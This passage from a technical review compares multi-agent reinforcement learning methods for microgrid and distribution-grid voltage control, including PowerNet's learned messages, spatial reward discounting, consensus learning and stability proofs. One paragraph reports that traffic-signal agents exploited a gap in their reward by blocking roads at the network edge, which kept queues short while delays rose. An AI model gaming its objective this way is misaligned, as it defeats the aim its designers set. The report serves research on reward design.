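*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) found neither droop control nor a learned controller clearly better at charging hubs for electric cars. In its test with a single hub, which involved no coordination between hubs, the average voltage under mild load was too low for 13 hours without control and for 6 hours with either method. When the test included the constraints of the car batteries, the voltage was too low for 12 hours with the learned controller and 11 with droop control. Under heavy load, neither method reduced the 17 hours of low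 voltage.

A more decisive test would tune the droop slopes for each network as carefully as the agents and compare the two on days when solar power pushes the voltage to its upper limit. It would also need to include faults and disturbances. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds these to the 2021 networks, and a later section examines them.

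## Microgrid generators that exchange learned messages

The batteries in the previous section sent their planned actions to their neighbours in a format the researchers fixed in advance. Agents can also learn during training what messages to send. *PowerNet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used learned messages to control the voltage of a *microgrid*, a small network that can run on its own when the main grid fails.

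An isolated microgrid has two layers of control. In the primary layer, each generator's inverter tracks a voltage reference with droop control, which leaves the voltage slightly off its nominal value after a change in load. The secondary layer then adjusts the references to return the voltage to 1 p.u. PowerNet works in the secondary layer, with one agent per generator, so it builds on droop control instead of replacing it.

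### One control step

Every 0.05 seconds, each agent measures nine quantities at its generator and the adjacent bus: the phase angle, active and reactive power, and two components each of the output current, bus current and bus voltage. It groups them by physical unit into four sets, and a small neural-network layer encodes each set separately.

The agent also receives a message from each neighbour. This is the neighbour's *hidden state* from the previous step, a list of 64 numbers that serves as the memory of a recurrent network. The agent then computes its own new hidden state:

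$$h_i' = F\big(h_i,\, E(o_i),\, G(m_i)\big).$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the agent's old and new hidden states, $o_i$ is its measurements, and $m_i$ is the messages from all its neighbours, joined end to end. The functions $E$ and $G$ are encoding layers, and $F$ is the recurrent network.

PowerNet joins the neighbours' messages end to end, which keeps each one separate. CommNet, an older method, averages them. If one neighbour reports a voltage 0.03 too high and another a voltage 0.03 too low, the average is zero, the same as if both voltages were correct. DIAL, also older, encodes messages before adding them to the other inputs, which can lose information too. However, each agent's network in PowerNet has a fixed place for every neighbour, so connecting a new generator means changing the networks of those around it. When Chen and colleagues added a generator to a group of twenty or removed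 one, they kept the trained weights that the change did not affect. Retraining from those weights was faster than starting again and gave better results.

The agent uses its new hidden state to compute a probability for each of ten voltage references, evenly spaced from 1.00 to 1.14 p.u., and samples one according to those probabilities. It then averages the sampled reference with the previous one to avoid sudden jumps. With equal weights, sampling 1.14 after a reference of 1.00 gives 1.07. The primary controller tracks this averaged reference.

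A message describes the sender's previous step, which reflects the messages the sender's neighbours sent one step earlier. Information therefore moves one link per step and takes 0.25 seconds to arrive from a generator five links away.

### How the receiver's errors train the sender

PowerNet's messages build on NeurComm, an earlier scheme from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020). The agents learn what to send during training, without being told what a useful message looks like. The simulator can calculate how a small change in one agent's message would have changed another agent's error, and it adjusts the sender to reduce that error.

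Suppose a sender measures $x = 2$ and sends $m = wx$, with an initial weight $w = 0.5$, so the message is 1. The receiver takes the action $a = m$, but the best action would have been 3. Its squared error is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. The slope of this error with respect to the sender's weight is

$$\frac{\partial (a-3)^2}{\partial w} = 2(a-3)\cdot x = 2\times(-2)\times 2 = -8.$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. The next time the sender measures 2, it sends 1.8, and the receiver's error falls to 1.44. The sender has learned to send a stronger signal even though its own error played no part in the calculation.

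In the real system, the best action is unknown, so the slope comes from the actor-critic objective. The principle is the same, and it extends over several steps, so an agent three links away can influence, through the agents in between, what the sender learns to send. Chu and colleagues conclude that each agent learns messages that improve the performance of all the others. Corrections flow backward only during training, so in operation the links carry only messages.

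The 64 numbers have no agreed meaning, so an engineer who records them cannot tell directly what a generator reported. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage and call the messages much more secure than raw measurements. However, the encoding does not encrypt the messages, and anyone with access to a receiving agent's neural network could study how it responds to them.

### How much of the gain comes from messages

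Chen and colleagues simulated a 34-bus test network with 6 generators and a larger microgrid with 20. A generator with voltage $v$ earns $0.05 - |1-v|$ if $v$ is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., $-|1-v|$ if $v$ is outside this band but still between 0.8 and 1.25 p.u., and −10 otherwise. If every voltage were exactly 1 p.u., the rewards would add up to 0.3 per step for 6 generators and 1.0 for 20, and the published scores appear to be on this scale. The table gives the average scores over 20 test episodes with load disturbances of 25%.

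| Method | What agents receive from others in operation | 6 generators | 20 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C (independent actor-critic) | nothing | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| MADDPG | nothing | 0.220 | 0.438 |
| ConseNet (neighbours average their critics in training) | nothing | 0.223 | 0.645 |
| FPrint | neighbours' action probabilities | 0.233 | 0.660 |
| CommNet | learned messages, averaged | 0.220 | 0.649 |
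| DIAL | learned messages, summed | 0.221 | 0.663 |
| PowerNet | learned messages, kept apart | 0.236 | 0.740 |

PowerNet scored highest on both networks. It also beat a conventional controller that uses a model of the grid to solve an optimisation problem at every step. That controller scored 0.134 and 0.598 and took about 19 times as long to choose an action.

On the larger network, DIAL scores 0.663 and IA2C scores 0.458, which is the clearest evidence that messages help. But ConseNet reaches 0.645 without any messages during operation, so agents that coordinate only during training can achieve most of the improvement over independent learning. Messages can also make performance worse. With 40 generators, CommNet failed to converge and did worse than IA2C.

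PowerNet's lead over DIAL, 0.077 on the larger network, has several possible causes. PowerNet keeps messages separate, encodes measurements by physical unit, smooths its actions and gives less weight to the rewards of distant generators. Chen and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time. The reward weighting cannot explain the lead on the smaller network, where they weighted all rewards equally.

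Smoothing might account for part of PowerNet's lead over DIAL on the larger network by allowing finer control of the reference. The ten references are about 0.016 p.u. apart, and the averaging formula allows values in between. If all voltages stayed within the band, the lead would correspond to an average improvement of about 0.004 p.u. per generator, a quarter of that spacing. A fair test would give DIAL the same smoothing.

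Chen and colleagues also trained a single central controller with PPO. On the smaller network, it saw all 54 measurements and nearly matched PowerNet, but took 5.25 hours to train, compared with 0.9 for PowerNet. On the larger network, with 180 measurements, it did not converge. In principle, a controller that sees everything can do at least as well as agents that each see only a part, so the failure reflects how hard the central controller is to train.

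All these scores concern the voltage at the generators. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that voltages at other buses may still leave the permitted range.

### Rewards that fade with distance

With twenty generators, a shared reward says little about what any one of them did. PowerNet reduces this problem with a *spatial discount factor* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Instead of the team's total, agent $i$ receives

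$$\tilde r_{i} = \sum_j \alpha^{d(i,j)}\, r_{j},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$, usually the number of links. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent's own reward counts in full, and the rewards of agents at distances 1, 2 and 3 count 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At $\alpha = 0$, each agent considers only itself, and at $\alpha = 1$, all agents share one reward.

Suppose twenty generators form a line, and each one's reward fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons the generator at the end of the line cannot influence. The plain sum of their rewards then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this falls to about 1.15, so the end generator needs far fewer trials to detect the effect of its own actions.

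The discount also changes the agent's objective. If an action raises its own reward by 0.010 and lowers the rewards at distances 1, 2 and 3 by 0.006 each, the team loses 0.008. But the agent's discounted reward rises by $0.010 - 0.006 \times 0.875 \approx 0.005$, so it learns to take the action. The best $\alpha$ balances clearer feedback against such selfish behaviour. Chen and colleagues settled on 1.0 for 6 generators and 0.7 for 20.

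The factor they describe as novel comes from research on traffic lights. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) used it to adjust the balance between greedy and cooperative control of the signals. Chu and colleagues then tested it together with learned messages on a simulated grid of 25 intersections and on a model of 28 intersections in Monaco, where each agent tried to keep queues short. They also simulated a platoon of eight vehicles that had to keep a steady speed and distance. The table gives the average cost over 50 test episodes (lower is better), followed in brackets by the value of $\alpha$ that worked best in training.

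| Method | Traffic grid | Monaco | Platoon catching up | Platoon slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 160.2 (0.9) | 369.7 (0.9) | 261.7 (1.0) | 2,209 (0.8) |
| ConseNet | 187.5 (0.9) | 528.9 (0.9) | 419.7 (1.0) | 1,038 (0.8) |
| FPrint | 155.9 (0.95) | 359.4 (0.9) | 57.8 (1.0) | 697.9 (0.9) |
| CommNet | 165.1 (1.0) | 263.0 (0.9) | 95.6 (1.0) | 950.8 (1.0) |
| DIAL | 214.4 (1.0) | 339.4 (0.9) | 246.4 (1.0) | 1,112 (1.0) |
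| NeurComm | 136.1 (1.0) | 226.3 (1.0) | 94.6 (1.0) | 934.7 (1.0) |

NeurComm incurred a 15% lower penalty than independent learning on the traffic grid and a 39% lower penalty in Monaco. Chu and colleagues tested its components separately, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. Keeping messages separate and including the neighbours' action probabilities each improved training in some of the harder scenarios, and the gains were additive.

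NeurComm did best with no spatial discount in all four scenarios, while IA2C needed a discount in three of them. The discount seems to compensate for missing information, because an agent that knows little about distant intersections cannot explain changes in their rewards, so those rewards only add noise. PowerNet still benefited from a discount on the larger microgrid even though its agents exchange messages, possibly because those messages contain less than NeurComm's, which also include the neighbour's current measurements and latest action probabilities.

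FPrint did best in the platoon, although it shares only action probabilities. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in easy tasks that need immediate reactions. The vehicles act every 0.1 seconds and the traffic lights every 5 seconds. PowerNet's interval of 0.05 seconds is much closer to the platoon's, so the large gains in traffic control are weak evidence of what messages can achieve in a microgrid.

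The Monaco test also produced unwelcome emergent behaviour, as better coordination helped the communicating agents exploit a gap in their reward. They kept queues short, but delays at intersections rose quickly. The agents had learned to block short roads at the edge of the network, which kept vehicles out and left only a small queue there.

### Why near neighbours may be enough

Both methods rely on the idea that distant agents matter little. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, made this precise. Let $Q_i$ be the total discounted reward that agent $i$ itself can expect, given the states and actions of all agents. The *exponential decay property* holds if changing everything more than $\kappa$ links away from agent $i$, while keeping everything nearer the same, changes $Q_i$ by at most

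$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

The proof needs four assumptions. An agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, its policy uses only local information, and rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $\bar r$. Under these conditions, influence travels at most one link per step. A change $\kappa+1$ links away cannot affect agent $i$'s reward before step $\kappa+1$, and from then on it can change each reward by at most $\bar r$. The total effect is at most

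$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1},$$

so the property holds with $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho = \gamma$, the ordinary discount factor for time.

This guarantee is very weak. The constant $c$ is the largest possible value of $Q_i$. With PowerNet's discount factor of 0.99 and only direct neighbours included, the bound allows an error of $0.99^2$, or 98% of that maximum. Reducing it to 10% would require information from up to 229 links away, which is more links than any of these test networks contains.

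The bound becomes useful if the effect of past states and actions also fades quickly. Suppose that, under any policy, the distribution of an agent's state and action is within $c'\mu^t$ of its long-run distribution after $t$ steps. Qu and colleagues show that $\rho$ then falls to $\gamma\mu$, with $c = 2c'\bar r/(1-\gamma\mu)$. If the distance between the two distributions halves at every step ($\mu = 0.5$, $c' = 1$), the error with direct neighbours is at most $0.97\,\bar r$, about 1% of the maximum value of $100\,\bar r$. Voltages that settle soon after a disturbance may meet this condition, but the charge level of a large battery does not, because it can depend on decisions made hours earlier.

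Without discounting, the simple argument fails because late effects count as much as early ones. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves that the decay still occurs if agents interact weakly enough, and reports it in many randomly generated examples.

The property can still hold when neighbours exchange messages. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) restates the result for policies that also use the neighbours' states. A signal that reaches all agents at once, such as a price, breaks the assumption of local influence. Many simulators also break it by solving the power-flow equations for the whole network at each step. In the inverter benchmark, for example, one inverter's action changes every voltage in that same step. The effect may still fade with distance, but this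 proof does not cover that case.

When the property does hold, the critic can ignore distant agents with little loss. Qu and colleagues use this in an actor-critic algorithm where each agent's critic uses only the states and actions of agents within $\kappa$ links. Each agent updates its policy using the sum of all critics' estimates in this neighbourhood, so the update still accounts for its effect on others. The agents exchange data during training and need no messages afterwards. If the state and action sets are small and training visits every local combination often enough, the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes can barely improve, with an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. That policy can still be far from the best one.

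The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood rather than the whole network. This reduces computation a lot on a long chain but only a little on a dense network, where almost all generators are within a few links of each other.

### 114 generators without messages

In *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Decentralized Inverter-based Voltage Control*, Xu, Zheng and Qu (2023) applied this algorithm to nearly the same task as PowerNet's, with the same reward formula. In operation, each agent uses only its own measurements. The largest network they simulated had 114 generators, compared with 40 in the largest earlier study they knew of.

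They argue that local influence is realistic here because their simulator models how currents and voltages build up in the lines. A change at one generator affects the line, then the load bus and then the next line before it reaches another generator. Over a very short interval, its effect on that other generator is too small for the simulator's numerical method to resolve. This justifies the assumption for one simulation step, but the agents act every 0.025 seconds. If the simulator takes several steps between actions, the effect can cross several lines in that time.

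Each agent contributes ten numbers to a critic's input. On the largest network, a critic that uses all agents' data has 1,140 inputs. The table shows the average number of inputs when the critic uses only data from agents within $\kappa$ links.

| Information in the critic | Average inputs | Average number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| all agents | 1,140 | 114 |
| $\kappa = 1$ | 54 | 5 |
| $\kappa = 2$ | 186 | 19 |
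| $\kappa = 3$ | 381 | 38 |

With 6 and 54 generators, agents trained with $\kappa = 1$ earned about as much reward as agents trained with full critics. With 84 and 114 generators, they earned more reward, and voltages fluctuated less. Both kinds of agents did much better than conventional proportional-integral controllers, which correct a deviation according to its current size and its accumulated total.

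On the largest network, $\kappa = 2$ gave the highest reward, and $\kappa = 3$ made training worse. The theoretical bound always improves with a larger neighbourhood because it covers only the error from leaving agents out, not the added difficulty of training a critic with more inputs.

Xu and colleagues also tested MAAC, whose critic receives data from all agents and learns which to pay attention to, rather than getting its neighbourhood from a map of the network. It performed about as well, but needed a more complex neural network and more computation. They did not test whether exchanging messages during operation would have improved their own agents, so the study shows only that a large group can manage without such messages.

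### Averaging what the agents have learned

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ConseNet, in which neighbouring agents exchange what they have learned about the value of actions. Each agent knows only its own reward, which may reflect a different task from the others', but together the agents try to maximise their average reward.

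*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the steps. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the value of joint actions for the whole group, with parameters $\omega_i$. After each step, it compares this estimate with its private reward $r_i$ and corrects it using the error

$$\delta_i = r_i - \mu_i + Q(s',\mathbf a';\omega_i) - Q(s,\mathbf a;\omega_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is a running average of its own rewards. It then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', and finally uses the new estimate to improve its policy.

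Repeated averaging spreads information through the group. Suppose three agents in a line hold the values 1, 4 and 7 for the same parameter. The middle agent takes the average of all three, and each end agent gives its own value a weight of two-thirds and its neighbour's one-third. After one round they hold 2, 4 and 6, and after two rounds about 2.7, 4 and 5.3. They approach the average of 4, although the two end agents never communicate directly. The agents do not have to reveal their rewards, which could suit generators with different owners.

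Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but they assume that all agents observe the full state and everyone's actions. Chu and colleagues object that collecting global observations in a large network causes delays and failures. In their tests, they gave ConseNet only neighbourhood data, and it performed worst of all methods on the Monaco traffic network. The intersections there differ in layout and available signals, so the same parameter may play a different role in each agent, and averaging it across agents can do harm.

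In *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2020) train agents to control a substation regulator, adjustable transformers and capacitor banks, all of which change voltage in steps. Neighbours compare their neural networks' outputs for a sample of past situations instead of averaging parameters, and each agent adjusts its network to bring its outputs closer to its neighbours'. The amount of data per exchange stays the same as the networks grow, whereas sending all the parameters would require more.

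This method performed about as well as a single central learner on test feeders with 4, 34 and 123 buses, which used three, five and eight agents respectively. It is decentralised only in a narrow sense, because every agent's policy takes as input the power at all buses and the positions of all devices. The agents therefore still need data from the whole network during operation.

Each agent also learns a copy of the entire group's policy, although it controls only one device. If broken links split the communication network, an agent can use this copy to guess what the others are doing, with historical averages in place of missing power readings. Gao and colleagues simulated failures about once a week that lasted five hours on average, and found little loss of performance provided repairs were not too slow. PowerNet's agents have no such copy to use when a message fails to arrive, a problem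 covered in the next section.

### Choosing partners by electrical coupling

In most of these methods, neighbours are agents a few links apart. In a power grid, the number of links can be a poor guide to how strongly two generators affect each other. Suppose generator A connects to generator B by one long line with a reactance of 0.5, and to generator C by two short lines in series with a reactance of 0.1 each. The strength of the coupling is roughly the inverse of the total reactance, so it is 2 between A and B and 5 between A and C. A disturbance at C therefore affects A more than the same disturbance at B would, even though C is one link further away.

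Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, choose partners by this coupling. Their task is more urgent than PowerNet's because generators can swing against one another and lose synchronism after a short circuit on a transmission grid. Each of the ten generators in their simulated 39-bus grid has a battery that can absorb or inject power to damp the swings.

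For every fault, the method reduces the network to equivalent direct connections between generators, and each generator's partners are the two most strongly connected to it. If the fault takes out one of the short lines between generators A and C, their coupling can fall below that between A and B, which changes A's partners. Each agent observes its own frequency, rotor angle and last command, plus its two partners' frequencies, so the messages are measurements with a known meaning. During training, the agents also periodically average their policy networks and then fine-tune them individually, because the generators differ in inertia.

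Al-Refai and colleagues tested faults at eight locations, three of which the agents had not encountered in training, with three fault durations at each location. They counted a trial as stable once all frequencies had stayed within a narrow band for 0.2 seconds.

| Controller | Data from other generators | Stable trials | Average time to stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| conventional, local | none | 0 of 24 | – |
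| conventional, central | full system state | 24 of 24 | 43.24 s |
| learned agents | frequencies of two partners | 24 of 24 | 11.95 s |

The learned agents also used 7 to 14 times less control power than the central controller. Al-Refai and colleagues take the local controller's failure as evidence that generators need information from the right partners. However, the local controller is also a fixed linear rule, while the agents can adapt their response as the swings develop, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of partner choice from that difference. A study would have to train the same agents with no partners, with random partners and with the nearest partners by number of links to isolate this effect. Al-Refai and colleagues leave testing the individual components to future work, along with delayed and lost data.

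No central coordinator gives commands, but something must still identify the failed line, recalculate the couplings and send each generator a new list of partners to receive information from. The batteries start to act as soon as the protection clears the fault, which in these tests happened 0.15 to 0.25 seconds after the fault began. In the simulation, the new list is available by then. On a real grid, a fast central service would have to supply it, or lists would have to be prepared in advance for every likely fault.

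## Stable voltage control when links are missing, slow or lost

On the two-bus feeder, inverters under droop control overcorrect and start to oscillate if they respond too steeply to voltage. Learned controllers can do the same, even if they score well on average in a simulator. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng et al., 2025) proves that a certain class of learned controllers is stable with any communication network, or with none. It also measures how much communication improves control in a model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD).

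Yuan and colleagues train these controllers by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. They solve optimal power flow (OPF) for many combinations of load and solar output, then train neural networks to reproduce the solutions from voltage readings. The proof concerns the form of the finished controllers, so it would also apply to controllers of the same form trained by reinforcement learning.

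### Earlier controllers with local readings only

In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to look for policies that always bring voltages back into the permitted band. Each inverter changes its reactive power at a rate $u_i = g_i(v_i)$ that depends only on the voltage at its own bus. They prove that the voltages return to the band if every $g_i$ is zero inside the band, strictly decreases as the voltage rises outside it, and has no upper limit on its magnitude.

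The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here it is $V = \tfrac12\mathbf{u}^\top X\mathbf{u}$, where $X$ is the reactance matrix of the linear voltage model. Voltages move at the rate $\dot{\mathbf v} = X\mathbf{u}$, so

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_i g_i'(v_i)\,\dot v_i^{\,2}.$$

Every slope $g_i'$ is negative outside the band, so $V$ falls whenever a voltage there is changing. This holds for any positive definite $X$, and $X$ is positive definite for any tree-shaped network whose lines have positive resistance and reactance. An engineer can therefore guarantee stability without an exact model of the grid.

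Shi and colleagues built this condition into the neural networks of DDPG agents, so every policy the agents try during training satisfies it. In simulation, these agents cut the cost of recovering from a disturbance by more than 30% and the response time by a third, compared with a linear rule. Ordinary DDPG agents often failed to stabilise the voltage.

Real inverters update at intervals, so their response can also be too steep to keep voltage stable. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) adds a limit on the slope that depends on the time between updates. On simulated single-phase and three-phase feeders, its agents cut recovery cost by 26.7% and recovery time by 23.6% on average compared with the linear rule. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) sets a separate slope limit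 for each bus, which lowered the average cost by about 5% compared with one uniform limit and about 18% compared with the best linear controller.

These controllers do not communicate, so lost links do not affect them, but they also cannot detect whether another inverter is already correcting the voltage problem or has run out of capacity.

### A condition on all controllers together

In the design of Yuan and colleagues, inverter $i$ reads its own voltage and those of its communication neighbours, which need not be its electrical neighbours. From these it computes a target $\phi_i(\mathbf v)$ for its reactive power and moves part of the way there:

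$$q_i(t+1) = q_i(t) + \varepsilon\,\big(\phi_i(\mathbf v(t)) - q_i(t)\big),\qquad 0\le\varepsilon\le 1.$$

If the inverter supplies no reactive power, its target is to absorb 0.30 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it absorbs 0.03 after one update.

The proof requires the controllers to respond downward to rising voltage *collectively*. For any two sets of voltages $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf v'$,

$$\sum_i \big(\phi_i(\mathbf v)-\phi_i(\mathbf v')\big)\,(v_i-v_i') \;\le\; 0.$$

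An inverter's term in this sum is negative if it injects less reactive power when its own voltage is higher. The earlier proofs' methods would require every term to be zero or negative, so inverters could not respond to voltages communicated from other buses. For example, inverter 1 might also absorb reactive power when the voltage at bus 2 rises. If its own voltage rises slightly while the voltage at bus 2 falls a lot, inverter 1 injects more reactive power and its term is positive. The collective condition allows this as long as the other inverters' terms offset it.

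On the two-bus feeder, let each inverter absorb 0.05 for every 0.01 by which its own voltage rises and 0.04 for every 0.01 by which the other's rises. Now $v_1$ rises by 0.01 and $v_2$ falls by 0.02. Inverter 1 changes its reactive power by $-0.05 + 0.08 = +0.03$, and inverter 2 by $-0.04 + 0.10 = +0.06$. The sum is

$$0.03\times 0.01 + 0.06\times(-0.02) = 0.0003 - 0.0012 = -0.0009,$$

so the pair satisfies the condition although inverter 1 alone does not.

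To make sure that trained controllers always satisfy it, Yuan and colleagues divide the communication network into groups whose members all exchange readings with one another. Each group gets a neural network $g_\ell$ whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the group's voltages, and each inverter's target is minus the slope of these functions in its own voltage:

$$\phi_i(\mathbf v) = -\sum_\ell \frac{\partial g_\ell}{\partial v_i}.$$

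The slope of a convex function along any straight line never decreases, so its negative never increases. The same is true of a sum of convex functions. The example above comes from $g = 2.5x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 2.5x_2^2$, where $x_i$ is the deviation of $v_i$ from 1.

This construction limits the controllers in one respect, although Yuan and colleagues write that it does not limit what the controllers can express, since the networks can approximate any convex function. Controllers that come from one smooth function must respond to each other symmetrically, so inverter 1 must react to bus 2 exactly as strongly as inverter 2 reacts to bus 1. If inverter 2 has little capacity, an engineer may want inverter 1 to respond to bus 2 without inverter 2 responding to bus 1. Removing inverter 2's response to bus 1 from the example still satisfies the collective condition, but no choice of $g$ produces the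 resulting pair of controllers.

### Why the voltages settle

Under the collective condition, the linear model has exactly one equilibrium $\mathbf v^*$. Let $D = (\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*)^\top X^{-1}(\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*)$ measure the squared distance from it, and write $\Delta\phi$ for $\phi(\mathbf v)-\phi(\mathbf v^*)$. After one update,

$$D(t+1) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 D(t) + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\phi^\top(\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*) + \varepsilon^2\,\Delta\phi^\top X\,\Delta\phi.$$

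The product $\Delta\phi^\top(\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*)$ is the sum from the collective condition, so it cannot be positive. Only the term with $\varepsilon^2\,\Delta\phi^\top X\,\Delta\phi$ can push the voltages away, and it represents overshoot. Its size depends on $L$, the steepest response of the controllers (the largest ratio between a change in their targets and the change in voltage that causes it), and on $\|X\|$, the largest eigenvalue of $X$. Together these give

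$$D(t+1) \le \big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2L^2\|X\|^2\big]\,D(t).$$

The bracket is below 1, and the voltages converge from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\|X\|^2}\Big\}.$$

On the two-bus feeder, $\|X\|$ is about 0.131. Controllers with $L = 20$, which absorb up to 0.20 for every 0.01 of excess voltage, need a step $\varepsilon$ below about 0.25. With $L = 5$, any step below 1 is small enough. If $L = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bracket is about 0.88, so $D$ falls to about 2% of its initial value within 30 updates. The bound is cautious, because droop control with a slope of 20 on this feeder remains stable up to a step of about 0.55. Operators can calculate the bound in advance, or reduce $\varepsilon$ during operation until the controllers behave well.

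### What the guarantee leaves out

Voltages are guaranteed to converge from any starting point only in the linear voltage model. Under the real power-flow equations, they are guaranteed to return to the equilibrium if they start close enough to it, and Yuan and colleagues leave the question of how close to future work. The proof also assumes that load and solar output stay constant while the inverters adjust, and it ignores the inverters' internal dynamics.

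A stable voltage can still lie outside the permitted band. Inverters that never react satisfy the collective condition, for example, but the voltage at bus 2 then settles at 1.075. Shi and colleagues guarantee a return to the band, but only by assuming that inverters can supply unlimited reactive power.

Capacity limits cause a further problem when controllers rely on one another. If inverter 2 in the example is stuck at its limit, its response is zero, so the sum reduces to inverter 1's contribution of +0.0003 and the condition fails. Yuan and colleagues cap the controllers' outputs in their tests and acknowledge that they have not analysed this step. The voltages may well remain stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. Still, the guarantee lapses when an inverter has run out of capacity, which is when support from the others matters most. A purely local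 controller avoids this problem, because capping a falling curve does not make it rise anywhere.

### What communication adds on the UCSD model

The UCSD model has 49 buses, 13 of them with solar generators that control voltage. The load and solar profiles come from campus data for February 2020 at 15-minute intervals. Yuan and colleagues scaled them up so that demand peaked at about 1.8 times its nominal level and solar power caused voltage deviations of more than 5%. They trained the controllers on 22 days and tested them on 29 February with 10% random noise added to the profiles. For each data point, the inverters made 30 updates with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Training and testing took place entirely in a simulator, which solved the actual nonlinear equations.

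The training also shows why local readings are not enough. The same voltage at one bus can require very different reactive power depending on conditions elsewhere. A controller that measures only its own voltage has to set the same reactive power in all these cases, so it learns the general trend. Controllers given readings from all 13 generators followed the OPF solutions closely.

Yuan and colleagues compared four levels of communication. The first partial network has separate groups of four, four and three generators, plus two generators on their own. The second has a group of twelve and an overlapping group of five. The total penalty for the day is the sum of the penalties for voltage deviations and for losses from reactive power.

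| Communication | Pairs that exchange readings | Voltage cost | Loss cost | Total cost | Reduction from no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 2.0614 | 0.3143 | 2.3757 | – |
| None | 0 of 78 | 0.6148 | 0.1571 | 0.7719 | 67.5% |
| Partial, small groups | 15 of 78 | 0.6001 | 0.1574 | 0.7575 | 68.1% |
| Partial, large groups | 70 of 78 | 0.5588 | 0.1623 | 0.7211 | 69.6% |
| Full | 78 of 78 | 0.5334 | 0.1653 | 0.6987 | 70.6% |
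| OPF | whole network | 0.1883 | 0.2673 | 0.4556 | 80.8% |

Without any communication, local controllers achieve about 84% of the cost reduction that OPF achieves, and full communication raises this to 87%. Full communication lowers the total cost by 9.5% compared with local controllers alone. Voltage cost falls by 13%, while loss cost rises by 5% because the inverters use more reactive power.

Which generators communicate may matter more than the number of links. The last eight links, which connect the generator at bus 41 to eight others, reduced the cost by 0.0224, compared with 0.0144 for the first fifteen. This comparison is fragile because each figure comes from a single test day and there is no measure of variation between training runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that new links should connect buses electrically far from the substation, where voltage problems are worst, to generators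 with spare capacity.

Even with full communication, a large gap to OPF remains. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the controllers having no readings from buses without a controlled generator, and to the stability condition ruling out some good responses. They did not train unconstrained controllers on the same data, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to the stability condition.

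They also tested the controllers with random errors in the voltage readings. An error of 0.5% is typical of smart meters in the United States, and 1% is the largest error that power systems allow.

| Communication | Total cost, no error | 0.5% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7719 | 0.7728 | 0.7751 |
| Partial, small groups | 0.7575 | 0.7580 | 0.7598 |
| Partial, large groups | 0.7211 | 0.7215 | 0.7233 |
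| Full | 0.6987 | 0.6987 | 0.6994 |

At 1% error, the cost rises by 0.4% without communication and by 0.1% with full communication. A likely reason is that random errors partly cancel when a controller combines thirteen readings. A shared error, such as a calibration fault that skews every meter in the same direction, would not cancel.

### Links that fail during operation

The proof covers links that were absent from the start. It does not cover a controller that loses a neighbour's reading after learning to use it, and Yuan and colleagues did not test this case. Their construction suggests a fallback. Each target is a sum over groups, so if a group drops its shared function, the remaining sum still satisfies the collective condition. But all members have to drop it at the same time, which is hard to arrange when the link between them has just failed.

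*Multi-agent Bayesian Deep Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Energy Management under Communication Failures* (2021) observes that most research on learning agents in microgrids assumes perfect communication. The strongest result on lost links comes from computer games. In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft and randomly interrupted the links between pairs of agents. Their method still performed well with up to 60% of links down. The outages were long, averaging 25 steps when 60% of links were down, because each link had only a 10% chance per step of having its state redrawn.

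In this method, a transformer extracts information from the other agents' memories and adds it to the agent's own memory. If a link is missing, the agent loses one contribution but can still use the rest. PowerNet gives each neighbour a fixed place in the input, so a lost message leaves that place empty.

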